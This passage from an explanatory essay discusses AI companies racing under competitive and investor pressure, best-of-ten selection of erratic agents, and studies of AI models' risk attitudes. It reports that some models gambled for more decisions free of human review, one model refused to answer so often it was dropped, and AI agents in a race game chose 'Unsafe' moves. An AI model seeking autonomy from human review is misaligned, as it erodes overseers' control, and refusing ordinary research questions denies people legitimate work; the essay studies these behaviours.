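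AI could have several winners if customers need different things, can switch easily between suppliers, or can soon get the leader's latest abilities in cheaper products. A developer that came second would then still do well, and the winner's advantage would be small. Gan's model includes an extreme case in which every developer publishes its discoveries immediately. Nobody can get ahead, and each developer's research adds to the danger from everyone's AI, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, followers need time to catch up, so the leader keeps some advantage.

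Even in a market with several winners, training costs could be so high that the weakest company has to close. Companies near the bottom may then gamble to survive, while safer companies have reason to be cautious and copy one another.

Developers may also be competing for an advantage that doesn't exist yet. If they expect whoever first builds an AI that can greatly speed up AI research to get far ahead of all rivals, they may take large risks even in a market that several companies share. Their behavior depends on what they believe about that advantage, and today's market shares are only weak evidence about it.

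### Selection by investors and customers

Selection can act on companies that never think about strategy, because investors and customers judge them by growth, revenue or product quality. Risky companies that succeed may look better on these measures than careful ones.

Whether losses are private or shared matters here too. Suppose careful firms have half of an industry's business and grow by 20% a year. Fast firms have the other half and grow by 40%, but each has a 20% chance of failing completely in any year. If the failures are independent and there are many firms, fast firms as a group grow by only 12% a year, and their share falls to about a third after ten years. If each failure instead destroys the same fraction of every firm's business, it doesn't change anyone's share. Fast firms then have 82% of the remaining business after ten years, however much the failures have destroyed.

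The argument extrapolates from evolutionary theory rather than from evidence about AI companies. It assumes that some companies are consistently more reckless than others, but real companies can change their strategy within months. The outcome also depends on how investors allocate their money. If they divide it in proportion to results, a risky company needs better average results to gain ground. If they fund only the best performer from a large group, risky companies have the advantage that Dekel and Scotchmer found in large winner-take-all contests.

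People also select among AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks. Suppose one model always produces work that scores 70, while another scores 90 three times in ten and 50 otherwise, for an average of 62. A customer who runs the task once should prefer the first model, but one who runs ten copies and keeps the best result gets 70 from the first and about 89 on average from the second. If developers then trained new models on the winning results, the erratic style could spread.

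This may be useful when failed attempts do no harm, as with rejected drafts of an essay. It is dangerous if an agent can delete files or send money while it works, because discarding the attempt doesn't undo the damage. Training that rewards every attempt in proportion to its score would instead favor the model with the higher average score.

### Measured attitudes to risk

Mikaelson and colleagues tested how AI models respond to risk, much as researchers test people, by repeatedly offering them a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing at about 7.6 tokens. The newer GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on the test's scale.

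In most of the model families studied, newer models were closer to risk neutrality and less affected by details of the situation. Older models could usually calculate the average payoff too, but they more often based their choices on other considerations.

Most of the newer models were also nearly risk-neutral in 13 realistic scenarios on topics such as farming, medicine and the AI's own resources. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in six of them. In one scenario, an AI chose how many of every 100 decisions it could make without human review: either a guaranteed number or an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 in one reply and explained that it should not try to maximize its autonomy. GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45. The later Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often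 that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

Four advanced models became more cautious as the average payoff of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 would accept about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the gamble, Opus 5 and Gemini about 15% less, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24% less. A test with small stakes could therefore make a model seem bolder than it would be with large ones.

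These tests measure what models choose in hypothetical situations, and all the gambles have even odds. They don't include the rare, very large payoffs that matter most in large winner-take-all contests, and they don't rank the models against one another. If only the best of ten agents won, a fair gamble could greatly improve an agent's chances, as in the ten-person contest described at the beginning. The tests don't show whether current models would identify this advantage and act on it.

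### AI agents in a race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They had seven AI models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game and extended it to as many as five players. The prize still went to whoever was ahead at the end.

The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe about equally often overall but responded differently to the risk, to their rivals' moves and to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five players, the link between rank and Unsafe choices depended on the model and the personality its prompt gave it. Adding players did not steadily increase or decrease Unsafe play, which doesn't fit a simple prediction that more rivals always lead to more risk. However, the comparison was not designed to isolate the effect of adding a player.

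It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that a model could recall the rules correctly and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving models the correct arithmetic could change their later choices, and so could relabeling the same options. An agent that chooses Unsafe when it is behind may be trying to catch up or may have misread the score.
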